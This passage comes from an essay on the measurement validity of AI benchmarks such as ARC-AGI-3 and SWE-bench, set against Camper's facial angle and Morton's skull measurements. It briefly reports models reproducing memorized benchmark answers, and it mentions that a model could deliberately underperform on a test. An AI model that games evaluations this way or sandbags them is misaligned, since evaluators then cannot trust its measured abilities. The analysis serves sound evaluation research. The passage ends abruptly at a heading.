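Supporting this claim requires games that the model was not trained on, and enough of them to represent the range. The foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones. It did this because of a problem with its two earlier benchmarks, which used coloured grids encoded as numbers. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number, though the prompt did not include the code. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC data. For ARC-AGI-3 it also tested whether its games differed enough from one another. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

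Astra was scored on 55 of the private games and must have finished all of them, because missing even the last level of one five-level game would have lowered the total to 99.4. If the 55 were a random draw from a large pool of games, we could be 95 per cent confident that Astra would fail to finish at most about 5 per cent of the pool.

One studio made every game under one set of design rules and kept only those that at least two people in ten could finish, so the games were not a random sample. The result supports a prediction about more games from this studio, which is a real achievement. Earlier in the year, researchers had written a harness, the software that manages a model's notes and tools, with three of the public games in mind. With this harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another game.

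#### It has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to test

According to the foundation, ARC-AGI-3 tests "agentic intelligence", which consists of exploring, modelling how an environment works, setting goals, and planning. To support this claim, the foundation has to show that high scores depend on these abilities and not on something else. It has dealt with luck fairly well. Apart from the easy opening levels, it accepted only levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts. It also kept out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, so that general knowledge would be of little use.

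ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track the state of play, which looks like modelling and planning. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, calls the result impressive but says that nobody yet knows how robust the capability is, which he considers the key question. We can't tell from the single score whether Astra is equally good at all four components, because the score adds their effects together.

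The claim also depends on a definition of intelligence. ARC is unusual because its definition came before the test, whereas Cuvier and Geoffroy started from the measurement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation, complained that AI researchers were testing for intelligence without defining it. He noted that two dozen psychologists had given differing definitions in 1986, and that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected some 70 definitions by 2007. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had.

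Chollet focused on learning because developers can give a machine skill at one task without giving it the ability to learn others. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can infer that they could have learned many other things. This inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the skill directly or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. On this view, the only single skill that demonstrates intelligence in a machine is the ability to learn new things across a broad range of tasks.

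The same reasoning casts doubt on a high ARC-AGI-3 score. The benchmark counts a model's actions inside a game but not the training that came before. A developer could generate millions of lookalike games and train a model on them, and the model could then play efficiently while learning very little that was new. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Private games make this harder but can't rule it out, so the claim that Astra learns efficiently needs evidence about its training, which OpenAI is best placed to supply.

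#### It is generally capable

The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In March, models failed at games that ordinary people could solve. Because the definition covers any skill, one such failure is enough to show that a system falls short of it. Astra's success in September removed that counterexample, but it did not show that Astra can acquire all the other skills the definition covers.

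Applying the scores to other tasks requires a reason to think the games represent those tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that they do because they combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". This argument from resemblance is a reasonable place to start, but it needs evidence of performance on the real-world tasks themselves. Marcus expects many problems there, especially in open-ended work where no program can check the answer, but results outside the games could prove him wrong.

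A more sweeping objection is that no benchmark could be enough. Raji, Bender and colleagues made this case in 2021 in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, using a Sesame Street book. In the book, Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms for tall things, carrots and things you find on a wall, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" fail in the same way, because any set of test items is specific, finite and tied to a context.

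Raji and colleagues also point out that benchmarks were first used for a more modest purpose. In the 1960s, buyers used them to choose a computer. From the mid-1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared datasets and scoring for speech recognition and machine translation, partly because the field had preferred attractive theories to measured performance. These benchmarks could show that one system translated better than another, and Raji and colleagues accept that they are still useful for such comparisons.

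A finite benchmark could still support general conclusions if its tasks were a fair sample. Pollsters can learn a good deal about millions of voters from a thousand of them because they have a list of voters to draw from. Nobody has a list of everything an intelligent system might have to do, so nobody can draw a fair sample of those tasks or say how far a particular benchmark departs from one. This is the stronger part of the objection, and it applies to ARC-AGI-3 as much as to the older benchmarks.

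#### Whether the links join up

Evidence for each link separately may not add up to evidence for the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that Kane's later remark, "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", presupposes that the links form a chain. To form one, each link must start with the same system, kind of task and conditions that the previous link ended with.

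When a benchmark and a job are described in the same words, it is easy to miss the differences between them. Both may involve "legal tasks", but the benchmark may consist of questions with the relevant text supplied, while a law firm needs someone to find current authorities, compare them and write a memo. Adding more such questions to the benchmark would not show whether a model can do the firm's work. In ARC's case, the system that scored 99.9 per cent was Astra together with a "provider adapter", software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A company that uses Astra without the adapter can't assume the score applies. Reynolds adds that developers and customers usually hold different pieces of the evidence, so it may be nobody's job to check whether the pieces fit together.

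### How often developers state the claim

The review of 445 benchmarks cited in *The Benchmark Trap* is the best evidence of how far benchmark developers make such arguments. That review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models reduced these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that were clearly off-topic, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

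For each article, the reviewers filled in a questionnaire on the construct the benchmark was meant to measure (which they call the "phenomenon"), the tasks chosen to represent it, how the developers scored the answers, and what the developers claimed based on the results. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are word problems from school mathematics, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored one.

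| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the construct | 78.2% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of similar constructs | 35.2% |
| Comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Some use of random sampling to choose tasks | 17.1% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

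The first figure is less reassuring than it looks because 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". In addition, 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks treated their construct as a combination of several abilities, which raises the same difficulty as ARC-AGI-3's four components.

The figures on sampling and statistics concern the claim that a model would do as well on similar tasks. More than a quarter of the benchmarks used at least some data chosen because it was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

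Benchmarks are also often said to measure a broader ability than their tasks test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics but want its developers to be clearer about how they move from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, so a claim about general capability goes well beyond what most of them tested.

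These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with three possible answers, that means they agreed about 68 per cent of the time. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, and it stops in 2024. Merely suggesting that a benchmark's design captured what users want could count as "any evidence", so the true share of benchmarks with a good argument behind them is probably well below 53 per cent. Bean and colleagues end with a checklist for developers, and the first item is to define what they are measuring.

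### Signs and samples

However weak these arguments are, most benchmarks have an advantage over the facial angle because they use samples rather than signs. A sample is a piece of the performance in question, and a sign is a feature that people believe accompanies a trait. An employer who wants a typist can have applicants type for ten minutes, which is a sample, or look at the length of their fingers, which is a sign. The facial angle was at best a sign of intellect, and without its supposed connection to the brain it had no bearing on intellect.

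GPT-6 Astra finished 55 unfamiliar games in very few moves, and that remains true even if every theory about agentic intelligence is wrong. Psychological tests have the same strength because they rely on samples of behaviour, though this also exposes them to sampling error, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*. When Ye and colleagues attribute a construct to a language model, they mean only a systematic pattern in its responses, not an inner state, which keeps the claim close to the behaviour sampled.

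The advantage is smaller when a score is used to support a broader claim. Astra's games are a sample of how it plays such games, but they are closer to a sign of whether it could run a research project. Using them that way requires a theory connecting the two, just as the facial angle did. Whether a score is a sign or a sample therefore depends partly on the question someone uses it to answer.

Reynolds recounts a case that shows why the difference matters. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucinations", meaning invented statements, because the tools were built to look up real documents. The companies were relying on the design as a sign of accuracy. When researchers took a sample by putting questions to the tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of the answers.

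Kate Crawford compared AI with craniometry, the measurement of skulls, in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021), where the chapter on classification opens with Samuel George Morton's skull collection. She argued that the racial ranking Morton's work served was a deeper problem than his measurement errors, and that debates about bias in AI can likewise focus on accuracy and neglect the categories themselves. She was writing about AI systems that classify people, not tests of AI systems. But her point about accuracy also applies to such tests, because measuring the facial angle more exactly would not have made it a better measure of intellect.

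### Training compute as a legal sign

Some AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a sign of capability. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

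The preamble to the EU's AI Act justifies the Act's training compute threshold by describing compute as one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. It also calls for regulators to adjust the threshold as technology changes and to supplement it with benchmarks. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. California's legislators stated in their bill that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and they asked a state agency to review the definitions every year.

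A sign such as training compute has practical advantages for lawmakers. Developers can estimate it before a model exists, which is impossible with a test score, and a model can't stay under the limit by doing badly on purpose. The case for linking compute to capability is also stronger than the case for linking the facial angle to intelligence ever was, since developers have repeatedly built more capable models by using more compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has even said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, if the logarithm is base ten, the tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds equals one unit of intelligence.

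In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) quotes Altman's rule and objects that nobody has shown intelligence to come in units. His comparison is the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness without measuring how much harder one is than another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. This is a good objection to Altman's rule but a weaker one to the laws, because a legal threshold does not require equal steps. It requires only that models above it generally need more scrutiny than models below it.

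The laws are more vulnerable to changes in how developers build models. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that developers trained ever larger language models from 2019 to 2024, but these still did badly on the first ARC benchmark. Scores rose when developers let models reason at length before answering, which uses compute after training. A threshold based on training compute alone would miss such gains.

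## Checking that the measurement gives the same answer twice

Kane's chain of inferences begins with the score. If a second measurement would give a different score, every later inference is in doubt. This can be checked by measuring again and comparing the results, which requires no theory of intelligence or capability.

Psychologists treat a score as a true value plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that does not come from error. The score's correlation with anything else then can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For example, a test with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate with intelligence at 0.8 at most. Perfect reliability raises this limit to 1, but a perfectly reliable test may still not correlate with intelligence at all.

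### Camper's skulls

Camper's figure for Europeans is the best supported on his list. He had a large collection of European heads, chose one for his plate, and wrote that many others he had carefully measured also gave 80 degrees. His figures for other peoples each come from a single skull, and several of those skulls were poor specimens.

The Angolan boy was still changing his teeth, with a new molar and lower incisor coming through. Camper knew this mattered, because elsewhere in the book he describes how the upper jaw moves forward as a child grows. He was comparing a child with grown Europeans, and the boy's angle would probably have been smaller had he lived to adulthood. The orangutan he measured at 58 degrees was also young, with no more than two molars.

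The Kalmyk skull had no teeth and no lower jaw. Camper supplied both from the skull of an old African man, which was about the same size. The facial line starts where the front teeth meet, so one end of the Kalmyk's line depended on another man's teeth. This makes it hard to interpret the result that the Kalmyk and the African both measured 70 degrees.

Camper thought the Tahitian skull's upright facial line might be an accident, but his accounts of the skull conflict. In his introduction he recalls sketching a Tahitian's lower jaw at Oxford in 1786, while in the chapter on the facial line he says he sketched the entire skull there in 1785. He could not have drawn the line from the jaw alone, because it runs to the forehead. Even if he saw the whole skull, he had no second Tahitian to compare it with, so he could not tell whether its facial line was typical. The same was true of the Kalmyk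 and the Chinese man, whose angles he kept. His translator, Cogan, wrote in the preface that only a very large collection of skulls could separate what is general in a people from what is accidental.

Camper knew that facial angles varied. The naturalist George Edwards had drawn an orangutan with an angle of 55 degrees, three less than Camper's, and Camper thought the difference could be overlooked, since "much greater are perceived in the human species". Yet three degrees is more than half the five-degree difference between his Chinese skull and either his European or his Kalmyk one.

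Even Camper's measurements of the same skull don't always agree. In two successive chapters, he compared the distance from the teeth to the ear with the distance behind the ear. For the Kalmyk, the ratio is 44 to 29 (about 1.5 to 1) in the first chapter and "nearly as 2 to 1" in the second. For the Angolan boy, it is 31 to 32 and then 15 to 17. Misprints may explain some of the disagreement, since Cogan complained that the edition he worked from was full of errors.

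### Where to put the lines

Blumenbach complained that Camper moved his measuring points on the skull, and wanted firmer ones. Later anatomists also wanted firmer points but disagreed on which to use. The table follows Blanckaert.

| Version | Placement of the lines | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camper, 1791 | Forehead to the meeting of the front teeth; ear opening to the base of the nose | The lines cross in front of the bone, so the angle has to be read from a drawing |
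| Cuvier and Geoffroy, 1795 | Bulge between the eyebrows to the edge of the incisors; ears to the same edge | The lines meet on the skull, where compasses can reach |
| Virey, 1801 | Base of the forehead to the upper jaw; opening at the base of the skull to the upper tooth sockets | A compromise between Camper's angle and Daubenton's |
| Jules Cloquet, 1821 | Camper's two lines, made to meet at the upper tooth sockets | Camper's angle understated how far the jaw projects below the nose |
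| Michel-Hyacinthe Deschamps, 1857 | Facial line continued down to the chin | Stopping higher up flattered humans at the expense of animals |
| "Jacquart's angle", 1850s | Lines meet just below the nose | A fixed point of bone |

The name "Jacquart's angle" is a mistake. Henri Jacquart, an assistant at the natural history museum in Paris, never proposed putting the point of the angle there. The American anatomist Samuel George Morton had done so in 1839 because he wanted a fixed point to measure from. Anatomists nevertheless prescribed "Jacquart's angle" until 1874.

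Two people could measure the same skull correctly by two of these methods and get different angles. Paul Topinard, an anthropologist in Paris, found in 1874 that a difference of five millimetres in the height of the ear opening changed the angle by three degrees. If the ear is ten centimetres behind the point of the angle, raising it by half a centimetre tilts the lower line by arctan(0.5/10), or 2.9 degrees, which is close to his result.

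The published figures changed accordingly. Cuvier, who by 1800 was drawing his facial line from the tooth sockets, gave 85 degrees for the European and 67 for the young orangutan, where Camper had given 80 and 58. Both gave 70 for the African, so the gap between African and ape shrank from 12 degrees to 3. Different specimens may account for part of the change. Whatever the cause, the orangutan's nine-degree rise was nearly as large as Camper's whole ten-degree range for living humans. Readers who assumed that both men had measured the same angle could easily have thought that anatomists had discovered something new about Africans and apes.

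### Instruments to replace the eye

Many early students of skulls judged the angle by eye or held a quarter-circle marked in degrees against the bone. In the 1830s Morton and a medical friend, Turnpenny, built what seems to have been the first facial goniometer, an instrument for reading the angle directly from the head. Jacquart made his own version in the 1850s from the illustration in Morton's book, and French anthropologists relied on it for about ten years.

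The surgeon Paul Broca, who led French anthropology in the next generation, wanted such devices to replace estimates that depended on an observer's skill, eye and sometimes "preconceived ideas". He also wanted travellers to carry the instruments, so he made them simpler and cheaper. *The Diagrammatics of ‘Race’* (Sommer, 2024) recounts that Broca's 1875 instructions for measuring skulls recommend Morton's goniometer and then describe a lighter one of his own. The German physician Johann Lucae saw bigger problems than the instruments. In 1861 he complained that collections were small and hard to get into, that everyone used different methods, and that nobody could check a published measurement without a good picture of the skull. He proposed publishing exact geometric drawings that other people could measure again.

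A few researchers also saw that they needed to measure more heads. Around 1840 Charles Martins and a colleague named Bravais used a new device to measure the heads of 140 Sami people in the far north of Norway. Martins argued that a skull brought home by a traveller might be exceptional, and that only an average over many heads could represent a people. Blanckaert finds that almost nobody took notice. Authors kept repeating older figures and seldom asked which of the rival angles those figures referred to.

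When anthropologists measured more people, the results cast doubt on the ranking. In 1856 Jacquart tried his goniometer on medical colleagues and found that the largest angle exceeded the smallest by twenty degrees. This spread reflected real variation between people rather than instrument error, and it was twice the difference between Camper's European and his African. Suppose that individuals within each people typically differ from their group's average by five degrees. The difference between two skulls, one from each of two peoples, then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 degrees. Camper's gaps between the Chinese man and his neighbours on the list are smaller, at five degrees each.

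### The dispute over Morton's skulls

Morton is better known for measuring how much skulls hold. He assembled almost a thousand of them in Philadelphia and used braincase volume as a proxy for brain size. For his 1839 book he filled the skulls with seed. Seed packs down, and his readings varied, so he changed to lead shot. With seed, his averages were 87 cubic inches for the skulls he classed as Caucasian, 80 for Native Americans and 78 for Africans. With shot, in 1849, the averages for the same groups were 92, 79 and 83.

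In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould noticed that the change of filling had affected some groups more than others. By his reconstruction, the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American by 2.2 and the Caucasian by 1.8. Careless measurement with seed should have affected every group about equally. Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously pressed the seed hard into Caucasian skulls and filled African ones lightly. Gould's book *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) made Morton a standard classroom example of scientific bias.

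In *The Mismeasure of Science*, Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011) remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose volumes Morton had published. Only seven of his shot measurements were significantly off, and the errors did not favour Caucasians. The three skulls he had overestimated most were an Egyptian skull that he considered African, a Seminole skull and another African skull. Lewis and colleagues also found mistakes in Gould's arithmetic. His recalculated average for Native Americans left out 34 skulls from small samples, including six small skulls that his own rule should have kept.

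Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, pointed out that Gould had never doubted the shot measurements. He had used them as the accurate standard for judging the seed measurements. Remeasuring a skull today can't reveal how hard somebody pressed seed into it in the 1830s. Weisberg and Paul are right about this, but Lewis and colleagues had a second argument that does bear on the seed measurements. Morton published both seed and shot readings for individual skulls only for Native Americans, and the changes between the two ranged from a loss of 10 cubic inches to a gain of 12, with no apparent pattern among the different peoples. For the other groups, Gould had guessed which skulls went into the 1839 averages.

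Better evidence comes from the volumes Morton wrote beside the entries in his copy of his 1840 catalogue. *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) argues that these are missing seed measurements. Two of the skulls belonged to the Scottish phrenologist George Combe and never entered Morton's collection, so Morton must have measured them around the time of the 1839 book, before he began using shot. The notes allow direct comparisons for 42 more skulls. When Morton switched from seed to shot, the average measured volume rose by 1.9 cubic inches for the African skulls and 3.4 for the Caucasian ones, the reverse of the pattern Gould had reported. Gould's figures probably differ because the sample changed, since Morton had borrowed many of the skulls he measured in 1839 and did not measure those again. Mitchell's comparison includes only five African skulls, so it can't rule out a bias, but it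 removes the main reason for suspecting one.

Morton measured skull volumes well, at least after he switched to shot. Lewis and colleagues conclude that his methods kept his prejudices out of his results, which seems right for the volumes but not for the conclusions he drew from them. Mitchell compares Morton with Friedrich Tiedemann, a German anatomist who in 1836 published measurements of 248 skulls, which he had filled with millet and weighed. The averages calculated from Tiedemann's tables are 39.6 ounces of millet for Caucasians and 37.2 for Africans. Caucasians rank highest and Africans lowest, as in Morton's 1839 book.

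Tiedemann never calculated the averages. He compared the ranges, 27.8 to 57.5 ounces for Caucasians and 25.0 to 54.3 for Africans, and saw that they overlapped almost completely. He concluded that anatomy gave no grounds for placing Africans below Europeans in intellect, and he condemned the slave trade. Morton used averages and disregarded the ranges, and neither man explained his choice.

Tiedemann needed only to show that the skulls gave no grounds for a ranking. Ranking minds by skull volume takes more support, because it needs evidence that people with larger braincases think better, and measuring skull volume more carefully can't provide that. Lewis and colleagues doubt that Morton equated volume with intelligence, but Mitchell observes that Morton's opinions of various peoples' minds follow the order of his volumes fairly closely. Climate is a more ordinary explanation for the differences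 in volume, since the average for a human population seems to depend largely on it. Morton's skulls also weren't a representative sample of any population, because he measured whatever other people collected for him.

### One model, several scores

A benchmark score depends on the test setup as well as the model. The evaluator has to choose the software around the model, the wording of the task, how much computing the model may use and how to mark its answers. Each choice can change the score, much as the choice of lines changed the facial angle.

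The software used to run a model can greatly affect its score. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's score had also been far lower without the adapter that preserved its reasoning. A model that keeps losing the reasoning behind its plans will waste moves, and because the benchmark uses squared scoring, taking 19 per cent more moves than the baseline on every level is enough to lower a score from 100 per cent to 70.3.

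Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are correct. The adapted score is more useful to a company that plans to use the adapted setup, and the standard score is more useful to someone comparing models from several developers under equal conditions. A headline can mislead readers if it gives one score without the setup, or compares one developer's adapted score with another's standard score.

The prompt, the text that gives the model its task, can also change the score. One evaluator may ask for the answer alone, while another asks the model to write out its steps first. On a long calculation, the second prompt lets the model record intermediate results, so the same model may score higher. A prompt that doesn't specify a format can lower the score for a different reason, since the model may reply with a correct sentence when the marking program accepts only a bare number. An evaluator can check for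 these effects by running several reasonable wordings and reporting how far the scores spread, just as two assistants can measure the same skull to see whether their results agree.

Effort means how long a model may reason and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model solves a kind of task on 60 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the evaluator allows three attempts and counts any success, the model passes with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 per cent. If it must succeed all three times, the probability is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. The same model can therefore score about 22, 60 or 94 per cent depending on the rule. Someone who can check the answers and discard the bad ones may care about the highest figure, while someone who wants to leave the model unattended should care more about the lowest.

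Finally, the grader makes mistakes, whether it is a person, a simple program or another language model. If a model's true success rate is *p*, and the grader accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the reported score is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If a grader accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 69.5, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 86.5. The first score is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Grading errors multiply any difference between models by *s* − *f*, so here a difference of 20 points becomes 17. Marking the answers again with the same program would reproduce these scores exactly, so an evaluator needs a different grader, or a careful human check of a sample, to find the errors.

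### How much could be luck

Even with every setting fixed, a score depends on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Imagine that two models each attempt 100 independent tasks, drawn separately from the same large pool, and that one gets 70 per cent right and the other 79. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.79 × 0.21/100) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points. The observed gap of 9 points is about one and a half standard errors. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −3 to +21 points, so the second model is probably better, but the first could be slightly ahead. With the same two percentages, it would take about 180 tasks for each model to bring the lower end of the interval up to zero.

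If both models attempt the same tasks, as they usually do, the evaluator can often learn more from the same data. Only the tasks on which the models differ contribute to the gap. Suppose the better model alone solves 12 tasks and the other alone solves 3. The gap is still 9 points, but its standard error is √(12 + 3 − 9²/100)/100, or 3.8 points, so luck is a much poorer explanation. If they instead solve 24 and 15 tasks alone, the standard error is 6.2 points and the comparison is no clearer than before. Other people need the results for each task to calculate this, and a published pair of percentages doesn't include them.

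Tasks that resemble one another, by contrast, increase the standard error. Suppose each separately drawn set of 100 tasks consists of 20 groups of five, with each group built around one document or puzzle, and results within a group correlate at 0.5. The variance is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the standard error rises from about 6 points to nearly 11. The 100 tasks then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

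These calculations are simple, but few of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed included any. They also don't cover every source of error. Adding tasks reduces sampling error, but it would not narrow the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two setups.

### Whether the order is steadier than the scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has argued that models' rankings on a benchmark can be stable even when their absolute scores are not. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He studies why they have driven progress despite their faults.

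Rankings can be steadier than scores because many disturbances affect every model alike. If a new set of questions is harder, all the scores may fall by ten points while the order stays the same. The imperfect grader described above also preserves the order, provided it errs at the same rates for every model and accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Two of the best-known results in the history of benchmarks were comparisons of this kind. Quanta Magazine recounts that in 1987 DARPA's first speech benchmark showed that the leading AI systems did no better than crude statistical methods. In 2012 a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying the pictures in the ImageNet benchmark, and research turned towards such networks. In both cases researchers could act on the comparison without knowing what any particular percentage meant.

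The argument depends on the disturbance affecting all models alike, and often it doesn't. An adapter made for one developer's models may add 30 points to their scores and nothing to other models' scores. A grader can also favour one model over another. Suppose one model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and another 74 per cent, and the grader accepts every correct answer. If it also accepts 20 per cent of the first model's wrong answers, because they are fluently written, but only 5 per cent of the second's, the scores become 76 and 75.3 and the order reverses. Contamination, where a model's training data included the test questions, can do the same. When models are only a point or two apart, sampling error alone may change their order.

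Tiedemann's skulls show how a ranking can change when measurements are added. In 1837 he enlarged his collection of measurements to 489. In the averages calculated from his figures, the group he called Malay dropped from third place out of five to last, while Caucasians stayed first.

A ranking also doesn't show how well a system performs in absolute terms, which is what many users most need to know. A hospital considering an AI system for checking prescriptions needs to know how often it misses a dangerous one, and the best of five systems may still miss too many. Regulators who set a limit on a dangerous ability also need to know whether a model has crossed it, whatever the model's rank.

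A ranking can be stable and still be based on the wrong thing. Caucasian skulls had the largest average volume in Morton's seed measurements, in his shot measurements and in both of Tiedemann's collections. The two men worked independently with different materials and agreed fairly well, but only about the capacity of the skulls they happened to have.

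## Finding what else can change the score

Two people may get the same reading from a skull or an AI model and both be measuring something other than the construct they care about. An irrelevant influence is anything that changes a score without changing the construct. To find one, a researcher changes the suspected influence, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the score changes. For the facial angle, this takes only a drawing and basic trigonometry.

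### One angle and two unknowns

Take a head whose forehead point is 90 millimetres above the front teeth. Call the horizontal distance by which the teeth stand in front of the forehead the offset. The facial line is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are the height and the offset, so

tan(facial angle) = height / offset.

The offset is 90 / tan 80°, or about 16 millimetres, at 80 degrees and 90 / tan 70°, or about 33 millimetres, at 70 degrees. The extra 17 millimetres can come from a jaw that sits further forward, a forehead that slopes further back, or many combinations of the two.

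| Change to the 80-degree head | Offset | Facial angle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 mm | 80° |
| Teeth 17 mm forward | 33 mm | 70° |
| Forehead 17 mm back | 33 mm | 70° |
| Teeth 10 mm forward, forehead 7 mm back | 33 mm | 70° |
| Teeth 27 mm forward, forehead 10 mm forward | 33 mm | 70° |

The last row is the most awkward for Cuvier and Geoffroy, because the angle is ten degrees lower than in the original head even though the forehead is a centimetre further forward, which if anything leaves more room for the brain.

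The offset is the difference between the positions of the forehead and the teeth, so nobody can work out both positions from the angle, however exactly they measure it. An anatomist who also records how far each lies in front of the ear opening can see which has moved. Camper had no doubt about his African skull, and wrote that its facial line leaned back because the upper jaw projected.

### What growing up does to the angle

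Age also changes the facial angle. Camper found that a newborn's forehead and chin lie on the same vertical line, which makes the angle roughly 90 degrees. By the first birthday, the forehead projects in front of that line. Then the teeth come through and the upper jaw grows forward. An adult's upper jaw is about three times its size at birth, or four times with the teeth included. If the angle measured intellect, a one-year-old would rank above its parents. In old age, people lose their teeth and the upper jaw shrinks inwards, so the profile should become more upright again.

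Camper's apes suggest how much growing up can change the facial angle. His young orangutan measured 58 degrees. A much bigger ape from Borneo, four feet five inches tall, measured 47, with a flatter forehead and a jaw that came further forward. It was almost certainly an adult orangutan, since orangutans are the only great apes on Borneo, though Camper took it for a separate species. The 11-degree difference is larger than the 10-degree range Camper gave for all living humans, and much of it probably came from growing up.

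A benchmark score can also reflect other things besides ability, and evaluators can separate their effects in the same way, by changing one thing at a time.

### Questions the model has seen before

Popular test questions circulate online with their answers, so they can easily end up in training data. A model trained on a question may reproduce its answer without being able to solve similar ones. The best check for this contamination is to ask a new question that requires the same work.

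Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *VeRA*. They had GPT-5 turn each test problem into a small program with a question template, a rule for filling in the blanks and a calculation of the answer. If Alice has five apples and gives Bob two in the original problem, the program can change the names and numbers and still subtract correctly. Each program also had to reproduce the known answer to the original problem. Auditors with doctorates solved 220 of the competition-level items without seeing the code and accepted all of them. Sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the old and new versions five times each.

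| Benchmark | Difficulty and circulation | Original problems | Fresh versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy, very widely circulated | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, little circulated | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely circulated | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, circulated for a year longer | 84.5% | 70.3% |

All sixteen models did worse on the fresh AIME 2024 problems. Their ranking also changed, with GLM-4.6 falling from a tie for fourth to twelfth. One model solved a problem about a square grid but failed the new version, where it still treated the grid as square even though the shape had changed.

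Another possible explanation is that a program filling in blanks may choose messier numbers than AIME's examiners do. But that should affect both years equally, and the edits to the two sets were similar in size. Even if messier numbers caused the entire seven-point fall on AIME 2025, another seven points of the fall on AIME 2024 would remain unexplained. Familiarity is the most likely reason, although only the developers, who hold the training data, could confirm it.

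Sometimes a model's own output provides more direct evidence. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, and a model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models about the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the bug report and the official fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from a later release of the software.

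Recitation of this kind proves exposure but doesn't measure how much it raised the score. Fresh versions of the test can be used to estimate the increase, though exposure may not be its cause, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### Practice with the format

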